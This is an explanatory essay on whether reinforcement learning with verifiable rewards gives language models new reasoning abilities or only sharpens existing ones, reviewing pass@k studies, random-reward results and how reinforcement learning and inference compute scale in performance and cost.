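DeepSeek described R1-Zero's reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as selecting among candidate solutions that pretraining had supplied. If RLVR does only that, the new scaling axis is mainly a better way of using pretraining, and its gains should stop once a model reliably gives the best answers it could already give occasionally. The case for calling RLVR a new paradigm is stronger if it also leads to solutions that the base model could not reach, because it would then be a separate source of capability. Researchers have repeatedly tested whether it does since early 2025, and their results conflict.

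### Pass@k

Most of these tests use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At large k, pass@k indicates which problems a model can solve given many attempts. Researchers don't know p, the chance that a single answer is correct, so they estimate pass@k by sampling n answers and calculating the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain a correct one. With one correct answer among four, three of the six possible pairs include it, so the estimated pass@2 is 50%.

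Suppose a base model solves a problem 2% of the time. The chance that it fails 256 times in a row is 0.98^256, or about 0.6%, so pass@256 is about 99%. If training then raises the single-try success rate (pass@1) thirtyfold, to 60%, pass@256 hardly changes because it was already close to its maximum.

A claim that a model "could not reach" a solution should also state how many attempts the model had. A language model gives every token some probability, so in principle it could write any solution. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts a problem as within a model's reach if the model solves it at least once in a stated number of attempts. Failure is weaker evidence than success, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time still has an 8% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

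### Ten steps in a row

Suppose a task consists of ten such steps, every step has to be right, and the model cannot go back. The base model's chance of completing the task is 0.02^10, or about 1 in 10^17, and the trained model's is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. For the whole task, pass@256 rises from practically zero to about 79%. Training only made an existing solution to each step more likely, but on the whole task it looks like a new ability. Nobody could sample the roughly 10^17 answers needed to see the base model complete the task, given that R1-Zero's entire training produced 5.3 million.

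Even so, the base model could do every step. If a program checked up to 256 attempts at each step and kept a correct one before moving on to the next, the base model would finish the task about 94% of the time. So whether reinforcement learning "added" the ability depends partly on whether anyone can check the intermediate steps. On most long tasks nobody can do this easily, and a correct answer among 256 is of little use to someone who can't recognise it.

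The gain also makes further learning possible, since RLVR needs some correct answers to learn from. At a success rate of 1 in 10^17, a group of sixteen answers would almost never contain a correct one, but at 0.6% about one group in eleven would. Training that only selects on short steps can therefore give a model successes to learn from on longer tasks.

Real steps differ in difficulty, and models can sometimes notice a mistake and correct it. Some steps may be beyond the base model, and then no amount of sampling would help. Still, the arithmetic is a reason not to assume that a pass@k result on short problems will hold for long tasks.

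### Evidence that base models already had the solutions

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for selection, the view that reinforcement learning brings out abilities the base model already has. It compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven.

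Yue and colleagues also trained the same Qwen model themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

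On the test problems, the last 300 steps raised accuracy by about three points and lowered pass@256 by more than four. The model became more reliable on some problems it could already solve but no longer solved others within 256 attempts.

This loss of coverage does not seem inevitable. The table shows training with GRPO, but Yue and colleagues also tried five other algorithms. One of them, Reinforce++, ended less than a point above the base model at pass@256 on all three sets of problems, which is best read as no change. A month earlier, *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), from the project that had trained several of the models they tested, had come to a very different conclusion. It reported gains of roughly 10 to 30 points at pass@8 and called the training a "genuine enhancement" and "not merely reranking". But eight attempts are too few to show whether training added abilities. A base model that solves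 a problem 2% of the time has only a 15% chance of solving it within eight attempts, so training that just made the same solution more likely would raise pass@8 a great deal.

A more serious objection is that a model can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues read the base model's chains of thought for the AIME problems that were hardest for it, and found valid reasoning for five of the six they could judge. They got similar results in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. But *Steepest Paths First* (2026) notes that Wen and colleagues found lasting gains from RLVR when a judge had to accept the reasoning as well as the answer. At least part of the base models' lead in mathematics may therefore be due to luck.

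In distillation, a model trains on chains of thought written by a stronger model. Yue and colleagues found that a Qwen model distilled from R1 beat its base model at every k. The small model evidently could learn new solutions, but it did not find them through its own attempts during reinforcement learning.

Later studies examined what reinforcement learning changes within a single answer. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes a program that used the base model's tokens except at the roughly 4% of positions where the trained model preferred a different token, and used the trained model's choice there. This recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% by itself.

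The base model could evidently generate most of a solution itself when given some guidance. Reinforcement learning still made a significant contribution, because the base model could not identify which tokens to change. Similarly, a chess player who got a grandmaster's advice on 4% of moves would receive it only once or twice a game, but might win far more often.

The results of two smaller tests agree with those of Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a model got right after training but not before, and the base model solved all of them when given up to 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why*, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19. The team then cancelled a planned longer run, which saved money but left open whether longer training would have changed the result.

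### Random rewards

One result suggests that some gains don't require correct rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using random rewards. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, so the gain from random rewards was almost three-quarters as large.

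Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct. Shao and colleagues explain the gain by the limit that GRPO places on each update. If that limit is 20% of a token's starting probability, a token that starts at 90% hits the lower limit at 72%. Its upper limit would be 108%, which no probability can reach, so the limit never blocks upward pushes. Over many random pushes, tokens that were already likely tend to become even more likely.

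This model often wrote code as part of its reasoning, without running it, and this habit was useful. The share of answers with such code rose from 65% to over 90%. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, by Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the paper, adds that accuracy and the use of code rose together during training.

Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, describes two alternatives. The first is that the model had already seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards might make the model recall stored answers more often. The gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, which took place after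 the model's release. The second is that strong models of any family can benefit from random rewards, and that the limit on updates has a negligible effect.

The measured gain from reinforcement learning also depends on the base model's starting score, which may be low because the model's answers aren't in the expected format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat the score a base model gets with a few worked examples in its prompt, which require no training.

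On any of these explanations, random rewards brought out something the model already had. This is the clearest example of selection, but it comes from particular models and an old benchmark. Shao and colleagues often found no gain from random rewards on Llama 3 or OLMo 2 models. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on only two of the tasks it tried, so the match between model and task seems to matter as well as the model family. The random-reward result is a good reason to distrust claims of new reasoning that rest on higher accuracy in Qwen models, but it does not show that correct rewards work the same way as random ones.

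### Longer training

In 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported that longer RLVR training helped with problems that the starting model never solved, which shouldn't happen if RLVR only selects among solutions the model can already produce. In their project, ProRL, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer than usual on several kinds of task. They periodically reset the reference copy that limits how far the model drifts, so that the model could keep changing. According to *Steepest Paths First*, ProRL achieved sustained gains in pass@k. The starting model had already learned from R1's chains of thought through distillation, so it was not a plain base model.

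Wu and colleagues then tested ProRL's released models with far more attempts, up to 8,192 per mathematics problem and up to 16,384 on some puzzles. Four of these researchers, including Liu, had also worked on ProRL, so they had no obvious motive to make ProRL look bad. For the second version of the model, they sorted the questions by which model solved them at least once.

| Solved by | Mathematics | Other tasks |
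|---|---|---|
| Both models | 1,349 | 1,039 |
| Only the trained model | 9 | 39 |
| Only the starting model | 62 | 113 |
| Neither | 127 | 666 |

After training, the model solved 48 questions it had previously missed but failed 175 it had previously solved. Some of these changes are due to chance, because a model that rarely solves a question may succeed in one round of sampling and fail in the next. But chance alone would have produced about as many gains as losses.

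ProRL's defenders argue that the base models are already too good at mathematics for training to add much, and that the real gains are in other tasks. The counts partly support this. The starting model failed on 136 mathematics questions and 705 others, so mathematics had fewer unsolved questions left. But the trained model solved 6.6% of those mathematics questions and 5.5% of the others, so mathematics was no more resistant to new solutions than the other tasks.

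Individual puzzles show both patterns. On a hard graph-colouring task, the trained model succeeded on 96% of single attempts and the starting model on 12%, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, including a second graph-colouring task and a planning puzzle called BoxNet, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts. On a leg-counting task, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model was ahead, 40% to 30%.

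Training length alone does not seem to explain ProRL's gains. Wu and colleagues also followed another training run, which used a variant of GRPO, for 300 steps. On a set of olympiad problems, pass@256 fell from 88.0% to 79.7%, with the largest losses late in the run. On the 2025 AIME, it rose from 70.0% to 73.3% partway through, then fell to 66.7% by the end. ProRL's mixture of tasks or its resets may matter more than the number of steps, but Wu and colleagues compared complete training recipes, so they could not separate the effects of the individual parts.

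### Larger models

Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied R1-Zero's approach to a model with a trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active for each token. After 3,600 steps, the model scored 89.1% on the 2024 AIME with one answer per problem. A model with 104 billion parameters reached 71.7% after 5,200 steps.

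Tang and colleagues also found that, early in training, pass@1024 rose and then levelled off while pass@1 kept rising. They call the first phase discovery and the second sharpening, and conclude that each side of the debate is right about a different stage of training.

Even so, they use "discovery" in a fairly modest sense. They describe the early gains as unlocking abilities that lay "dormant" after pretraining, and they call pretrained knowledge a "rigid upper bound". They plot the rise in pass@1024 without giving the numbers. They also doubled the maximum answer length every 800 training steps, from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, so some of the new solutions may simply have needed longer answers.

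*Steepest Paths First* offers some evidence for that possibility. When a model that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning could use its own thinking format and up to 16,000 tokens, its success rates at large k came close to those of the trained model. This suggests that the training mostly taught the model to fit solutions it could already find into a limited number of tokens.

Chess allows a more exact test because researchers can see the probability a model gives every legal move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on records of human games, then on written-out lines of play, and finally with GRPO on puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's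 top three, and sometimes strengthened a wrong move instead. These effects partly cancelled out, and pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models.

Shen and colleagues call it "tail discovery" when a move's probability rises from below 5%. But a move with a probability of 4% would almost always appear within 256 attempts, so by Yue and colleagues' standard the model could already find it. The two groups could therefore describe the same change in opposite ways. They disagree most over solutions so rare that a few hundred attempts would miss them.

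### Changes of strategy

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt to reconcile the results. They trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps and tested them on many kinds of task. The most common result was higher pass@1 and lower pass@1024, as Yue and colleagues had reported. But on BoxNet, which the Qwen base model rarely solved, training raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

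Small changes could reverse the direction of reinforcement learning's effect. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training data reversed the change in pass@1024 on a set of programming contests. On the 2025 AIME, the same mathematics training moved Qwen's and Gemma's results in opposite directions. Outside mathematics, too, one model often improved on a task while the other got worse. Gains in untrained fields, which supporters of the new-capability view often cite, might only mean that a habit from mathematics happened to suit the other task, an explanation that also fits the losses in other fields.

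Cheng and colleagues then compared the strategies in Qwen's answers to 240 questions, with 16 answers per question from the base model and 16 from the trained model. They used a language model to sort the answers by main idea. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16. In one programming problem, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, which repeatedly halves the range left to search.

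That 12.7% is better read as an upper limit on new strategies in this sample than as an estimate of them. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being absent from 16 answers, and a second batch of base-model answers would also contain some strategies that the first did not. The binary search example is stronger evidence because the strategy went from 0 of 16 answers to 11 of 16, so it clearly became much more common, but this doesn't show that the base model would never have used it.

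In one mathematical model of reinforcement learning, a language model first picks a strategy from a fixed list and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning removes the strategies that had less support in training on similar problems and leaves the relative odds of the rest unchanged. For example, on a new problem where only strategy C works, the base model might pick strategy A 95% of the time, B 4.9% and C 0.1%.

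- If training favoured B and C equally, A disappears, and the chance of picking C becomes 0.1 / (4.9 + 0.1), or 2%. Pass@1024 rises from 64% to almost 100%.
- If training favoured only A, C disappears and pass@1024 falls to zero.

Cheng and colleagues prove that coverage can grow or shrink in this way without the model gaining a new strategy. A higher pass@k is therefore not enough to establish that reinforcement learning created something. The proof can't show that reinforcement learning never creates anything, because it assumes a fixed list of strategies from the start. A model might also combine two familiar strategies into a third, and whether the third belonged on the original list depends on how finely someone divides the strategies.

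### How much of the conflict these differences explain

The choice of tasks best explains why studies disagree. When a base model already solves over 90% of the problems within a few thousand attempts, training can add few solved problems and could lose many. New solutions are easier to find on tasks like BoxNet, where the trained model outperformed the base model in two studies that used different starting models and training recipes. The base model also needs some ability to start with. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that, on artificial tasks, reinforcement learning brought real improvements only when pretraining had already taught the basic skills.

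Training length explains less than the dispute over ProRL suggests. In Tang and colleagues' run the new solutions came early, while in Yue and colleagues' coverage was already falling at the first measurement, so duration alone can't explain both results. The training method also matters. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reports that a version of GRPO that focused on making worse-than-average answers less likely, rather than also reinforcing better ones, largely preserved the variety of the base model's answers. Some of the narrowing is therefore a side effect of particular algorithms.

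The effect of model size is still unclear. A larger base model should produce more rare successes for training to build on, and Tang and colleagues' trillion-parameter model fits this expectation. But they compared their two models by single-answer accuracy, which can't show whether training added abilities or brought out existing ones. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a model with 14 billion parameters began solving 8 of 2,950 questions after training and stopped solving 23, so increasing the size from 1.5 to 14 billion mostly reduced both gains and losses. Outsiders can't run the comparison on o1 and o3 because OpenAI has not released their base models.

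None of this explains why identical training data raised Qwen's score and lowered Gemma's on the same test. Cheng and colleagues attribute such differences to the strategies each model tended to use before the training. This is plausible, but they analysed strategies only in Qwen's answers.

The experiments also provide little evidence about long tasks, because nearly all of them used short problems with a single final answer. More sampling would not help much with long tasks. If a base model failed a ten-step task 10,000 times, it might be unable to do one of the steps, or it might be able to do each step but rarely all ten in a row. Researchers could distinguish these cases by giving the base model correct but unfinished solutions and checking whether it can do the next step. If it could do so at every point, reinforcement learning would have made the model reliable enough to finish. If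 it always got stuck at the same step and the trained model did not, that would be much better evidence of a new ability than any of the pass@k curves so far.

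## How performance grows with reinforcement learning and inference compute

GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about a hundred times more pretraining compute than the model before, and each was much better. Reinforcement learning and inference-time compute can replace pretraining as the source of progress only if they also keep improving results as compute grows by many orders of magnitude, at a price developers and users will pay. o1's chart covered about a hundredfold increase in each of these two kinds of compute, equivalent to the increase between one GPT model and the next.

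### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a curve that would predict the end of a long reinforcement learning run from its beginning. Their experiments, mostly by researchers at Meta, took more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They settled on a sigmoid, or S-curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

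R(C) is the share of correct answers after reinforcement learning with compute C. Khatri and colleagues measured it on 1,000 mathematics problems kept out of training, with 16 answers per problem. R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and reaches the halfway point after 10,000 hours.

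| Processor hours | Score if B = 1 | Score if B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 30,000 | 50% | 56% |
| 90,000 | 56% | 59.5% |
| 270,000 | 58.6% | 59.9% |

When B = 1, tripling compute three times raises performance by 10, then 6, then 2.6 points. A larger B gets the model to its ceiling sooner but does not raise the ceiling.

The longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about as many, but on older chips and with a far larger model. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the rest of the run followed it closely. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, Llama 4 Scout, they fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted the result at 45,000. These predictions were good, but they extended to only two or three times the compute used for fitting, whereas Kaplan and colleagues'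 pretraining trends spanned more than six orders of magnitude.

### What raised the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues wanted to know which choices in a training recipe change A and which change only the speed of approach. In their first comparisons, several choices raised the ceiling:

- Two newer loss functions, which limit each update differently, did much better than DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO.
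- More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities, and the training formula is very sensitive to the mismatch.
- Larger batches of problems learned more slowly at first but ended higher.
- Longer answers, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, had the same effect.
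- A larger model had a much higher ceiling. Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute.

Other choices mainly affected speed. One was how to scale the advantages, the subject of the earlier dispute over GRPO's standard deviation. Another was to have some processors keep generating answers while others update the model, so that fewer stand idle.

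The division is less clear than it looks. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then removed them one at a time. Most of the runs reached a similar ceiling, including the one that went back to DAPO and the one that used less precise arithmetic. On Scout, however, the precision of the arithmetic did make a difference. A choice that fixes a fragile recipe may add little to a robust one, so nobody can give a fixed list of choices that raise the ceiling. ScaleRL consisted entirely of existing methods, which fits the view that progress here has come from making such methods work together.

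The formula also holds only for a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems. Khatri and colleagues increased compute by repeatedly training on the same roughly 52,000 problems. Pretraining would also flatten if a developer kept feeding the same text to a model of constant size. Pretraining kept improving because developers increased model size and data together, and the result for Scout suggests that reinforcement learning can raise its ceiling in a similar way. These experiments don't show whether new training problems would raise A as reliably as new text lowered the pretraining loss.

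### Telling a line from a bend

The middle of a sigmoid is almost straight when compute is on a logarithmic axis, so someone who has seen only that stretch can fit a straight line just as well and see no sign of a ceiling. Cheng and colleagues fitted both a sigmoid and a straight line to their two Qwen runs, one trained on mathematics and the other on mathematics and programming. Both fitted almost perfectly over the first 200 steps. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run bent towards a plateau and the line increasingly overestimated its scores.

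Predictions also worked better for mathematics, which both runs had trained on, than for planning or programming, where scores were erratic. Khatri and colleagues had tested their predictions on problems from the same collection as the training problems, which is the easiest case to predict, but developers mostly want to know how training will affect tasks outside the training set.

Cheng and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, both curves approximate how reinforcement learning shifts a model towards strategies that work. The approximation error grows with the square of the range covered. This explains why companies can honestly report straight lines, as Meta did in April 2026 when it described training scores for its model Muse Spark that rose with the logarithm of the number of steps. Such a line is evidence about the range it covers, but very little evidence about where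 the ceiling lies.

### Ord's comparison of the two axes

Toby Ord compared the slopes of the two panels in the o1 chart and concluded that increasing reinforcement learning compute improves performance much less than increasing inference-time compute by the same factor. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord found a later version with relative numbers, which confirmed that compute increases by a factor of about 100 across each panel.

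Over that range, increasing inference compute raised accuracy on AIME from roughly 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. Increasing reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, or some 16 points for each tenfold increase. The second slope is about half the first, so going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take four tenfold increases instead of two, or 10,000 times the compute instead of 100. That estimate is sensitive to rounding, and using 33 points per hundredfold increase, instead of rounding the slope to half, gives about 4,300 times.

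Ord took a second curve from OpenAI's launch of o3, this time on another version of AIME. Accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute, from early in o1's training to the end of o3's. The gain was again about 15 points per tenfold increase.

If the slopes differ by a factor of two, ten times as much reinforcement learning should improve performance as much as √10 (about three) times as much inference compute. Ord checked this by comparing models. o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and matched o1's results with about a third of the tokens. On two other benchmarks, GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3. That would fit another tenfold increase, but OpenAI had not said how much training GPT-5 received. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the curves because successive models also differ in other ways.

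### When the cheap increases end

Ord's essay also works out when the cheap early gains end. If pretraining costs 1 unit, total training compute grows as follows.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Each step down the table brings the same gain, but raising reinforcement learning compute from 0.01 to 0.1 times pretraining compute increases total training compute by only 9%, while raising it from 1 to 10 times pretraining compute multiplies the total by 5.5.

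R1-Zero was near the top of this table. According to Khatri and colleagues, its reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. Judging by a chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, the company was already using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind. He estimated that reinforcement learning had grown about a millionfold by November 2025 while total training costs had at most doubled, and that another millionfold increase would multiply those costs by a million. In the October version of the essay, he expected perhaps one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 before further gains would substantially raise total training costs, and in the November version he allowed for one or two.

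### Longer answers and who pays for them

Ord had argued earlier that reinforcement learning helps mainly by making long chains of thought useful. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Ord assumed was its base. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it used and drew a line through them. The gap between this line and the older model's score, at the older model's token count, is the gain from training at a fixed length. The rest of the gain comes from longer answers.

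| Benchmark | Gain at fixed length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had used the same data to attribute about half of the improvement to training. They compared the older model with the new one in its "no thinking" mode, but the new model still wrote about twice as much in that mode, a difference that Ord's method corrects for.

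His percentages are a good guide to who pays for the gain, but they don't separate its causes well, because the older model could not have used 30 times as many tokens to the same effect. Most of the second column therefore needed both the training and the tokens. The comparison also covers only one first-generation model. Ord acknowledged that the more important test would be to compare one generation of reasoning models with the next, and that outsiders lack the data for it.

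A company pays for training once but pays for inference every time it runs the model, and this difference determines how much reinforcement learning it should buy. Suppose a developer has spent $100 million on reinforcement learning and wants the improvement that either ten times as much training or three times as many tokens would bring. The training would cost another $900 million. Tripling the tokens would add twice what the developer would otherwise spend on running the model over its lifetime. Training is therefore the better purchase if that lifetime bill exceeds $450 million. A developer with a $10 billion bill should even increase training tenfold again, since the extra $9 billion would save it $20 billion. By Ord's own exchange rate, then, the largest companies have good reason to keep scaling reinforcement learning after it is no longer cheap, though smaller ones would stop earlier.

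Users may be less willing to accept a recurring cost. In the discussion of his essay, Ord noted that a $20 subscription comes to less than a dollar a day. A thousandfold increase in inference per question would raise that to several hundred dollars, and he doubted that most people would pay more than about $10. A commenter on Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), titotal, asked whether a translation agency would pay four times as much for half as many errors if a person still had to correct the rest. A company with a valuable engineering problem might well pay, so the limit on spending depends on the task.

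### Why the slope might be shallow

In an article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord also suggests that reinforcement learning should scale badly because a model can learn much less from each token it processes than in pretraining. In pretraining, each token provides about 3 bits of information for most of the run. In reinforcement learning on tasks marked right or wrong, the model writes a whole answer and then receives at most one bit. It gets the full bit only if it succeeds half the time, since a more predictable result is less informative. With answers of 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, or about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For tasks that take a million tokens, the gap is a hundred times larger.

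Ord acknowledges that some bits are more useful than others. Whether a proof worked matters more to a mathematician than the exact wording of a stranger's online comment. He suspects that the shortage of bits in reinforcement learning will leave models very good at the tasks developers choose, but with fewer unplanned abilities in other fields than pretraining produced.

A reader of the essay pointed out that this argument cannot explain the slope by itself. If reinforcement learning always needed 30,000 times the compute, its curve on a logarithmic axis would be further to the right but just as steep. The slope changes only if learning becomes less efficient as training goes on.

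Longer answers could have that effect. R1-Zero's answers grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If the compute each step uses is proportional to the length of its answers, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. A model whose score rises with the logarithm of its steps would then gain half as much from each tenfold increase in compute as it would if answers stayed the same length. Ord offered this calculation tentatively. It suggests limiting answer length as a remedy, but Khatri and colleagues found that a higher limit raised the performance ceiling, so a developer who kept answers short might save compute early but limit how good the model could eventually become.

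### Where inference gains flatten

A reader who commented on Ord's essay disputed the assumption behind an exchange rate between training and inference, which is that each can substitute for the other. The reader argued that every model's performance flattens with enough inference-time compute, and thought that GPT-5 flattens at a much higher level than GPT-4. In the reader's view, the purpose of reinforcement learning is to raise that plateau, and Ord had compared training and inference in the range where performance still rises with both. The reader asked whether xAI could match Grok 4's performance by giving the version from before reinforcement learning 100 times the inference compute.

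On long tasks, a base model almost certainly could not match the trained model through repeated sampling, because a hundred attempts are not enough for a model that almost never gets every step right. Ord replied that he agreed about the role of training and that his point was about cost, since the better model still has to write the long answer every time. The two positions are compatible, but they lead to different expectations. If each increase in reinforcement learning lets models solve tasks that no amount of sampling could solve before, a slope measured on AIME understates the value of that training, because AIME contains only problems that both models can attempt.

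Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) takes a similar middle position. It accepts that more inference is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already do. It also accepts that reinforcement learning has made some longer tasks possible for the first time, and that these tasks need long outputs because many have more steps.

### Whether the costs last

Epoch AI doubts the figure of 10,000 because it rests on a few points from one company's charts. Its complaint that the o1 chart has no numbers is partly out of date, because Ord had found a labelled version by November. Its stronger objection is that the slope belongs to a particular training recipe. In the comparison by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's curve rose more than twice as steeply as GRPO's. That comparison used much less compute than o1 or o3, but doubling the slope would remove the difference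 Ord measured. OpenAI also had little reason to use reinforcement learning compute efficiently in 2024, when it was a small part of the budget.

On recurring costs, Epoch AI's main reply is that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls by very roughly five to ten times a year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total bill fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. The savings come from cheaper chips, more efficient software, distillation, and models that reason more concisely. At the fastest rate, tenfold a year, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

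Distillation also makes the two kinds of cost harder to separate. In February 2026, a reader called Peter argued in another comment on Ord's essay that the output of expensive inference can become training data once someone has checked and filtered it. A developer would then pay for that inference once and sell a cheaper model trained on the output.

These are good reasons to think that any particular ability will become affordable, but weaker reasons to think that the newest abilities will, because falling prices do not help someone who always wants the best model available. Epoch AI also cautions that benchmarks may exaggerate how fast prices fall, because distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work.

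A model may also cost more to run because it is doing a larger task. In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt proposes measuring the cost of a model's work as a fraction of what a person would charge for it. Suppose a model does a one-hour task for $5 that a person would do for $100, and its successor does a ten-hour task for $50 that a person would do for $1,000. The cost has risen tenfold, but it is still 5% of what the person would charge, and another such increase would leave it at 5%. If the successor's work cost $500 instead, the fraction would rise to 50%, and another such increase would make the model more expensive than the person. Greenblatt uses the term "inference scaling" only when this fraction rises.

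He suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His illustrative curves use made-up data, so they explain the hypothesis but don't support it. A reader suggested testing it by checking whether the cost of the longest tasks models can do is growing faster than the length of those tasks. Still, the distinction shows why Ord's 30-fold increase in tokens differs from a tenfold increase in the cost of an agent's work. The problems in Ord's comparison stayed the same, so the additional tokens made each one more expensive.

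### Dividing a budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning

Since a better base model gives reinforcement learning more to work with, the returns to each depend on how much a developer spends on the other. Shen and colleagues measured this with their small chess models, for which they could afford 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. They summarise the results in a joint law:

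R = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C_RL / C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles the model solves with one attempt, N its number of parameters, T the number of tokens in pretraining and L the loss at the end of pretraining. C_RL is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of 10²⁰ operations. The first term is the value of R for a model with loss L when C_RL equals C_ref. The second term adds g for every factor of ten that C_RL is above C_ref, or subtracts g for every factor of ten below.

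Both terms depend on pretraining. The ranking of models by pretraining loss predicted their ranking after reinforcement learning, and the correlation rose from 0.93 to 0.99 as the models received more reinforcement learning. Models that had seen more tokens also improved faster, with a correlation of 0.84 between g and the logarithm of T. The number of parameters mattered less for the speed of improvement.

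When total compute was small, it was best to use nearly all of it for pretraining. As compute grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. Shen and colleagues used the law to extrapolate across model sizes and estimated the best share at about 20% for 50 million parameters and 28% for 680 million. These shares are for solving a puzzle in a single attempt, and more pretraining was often better for solving it within 16 attempts.

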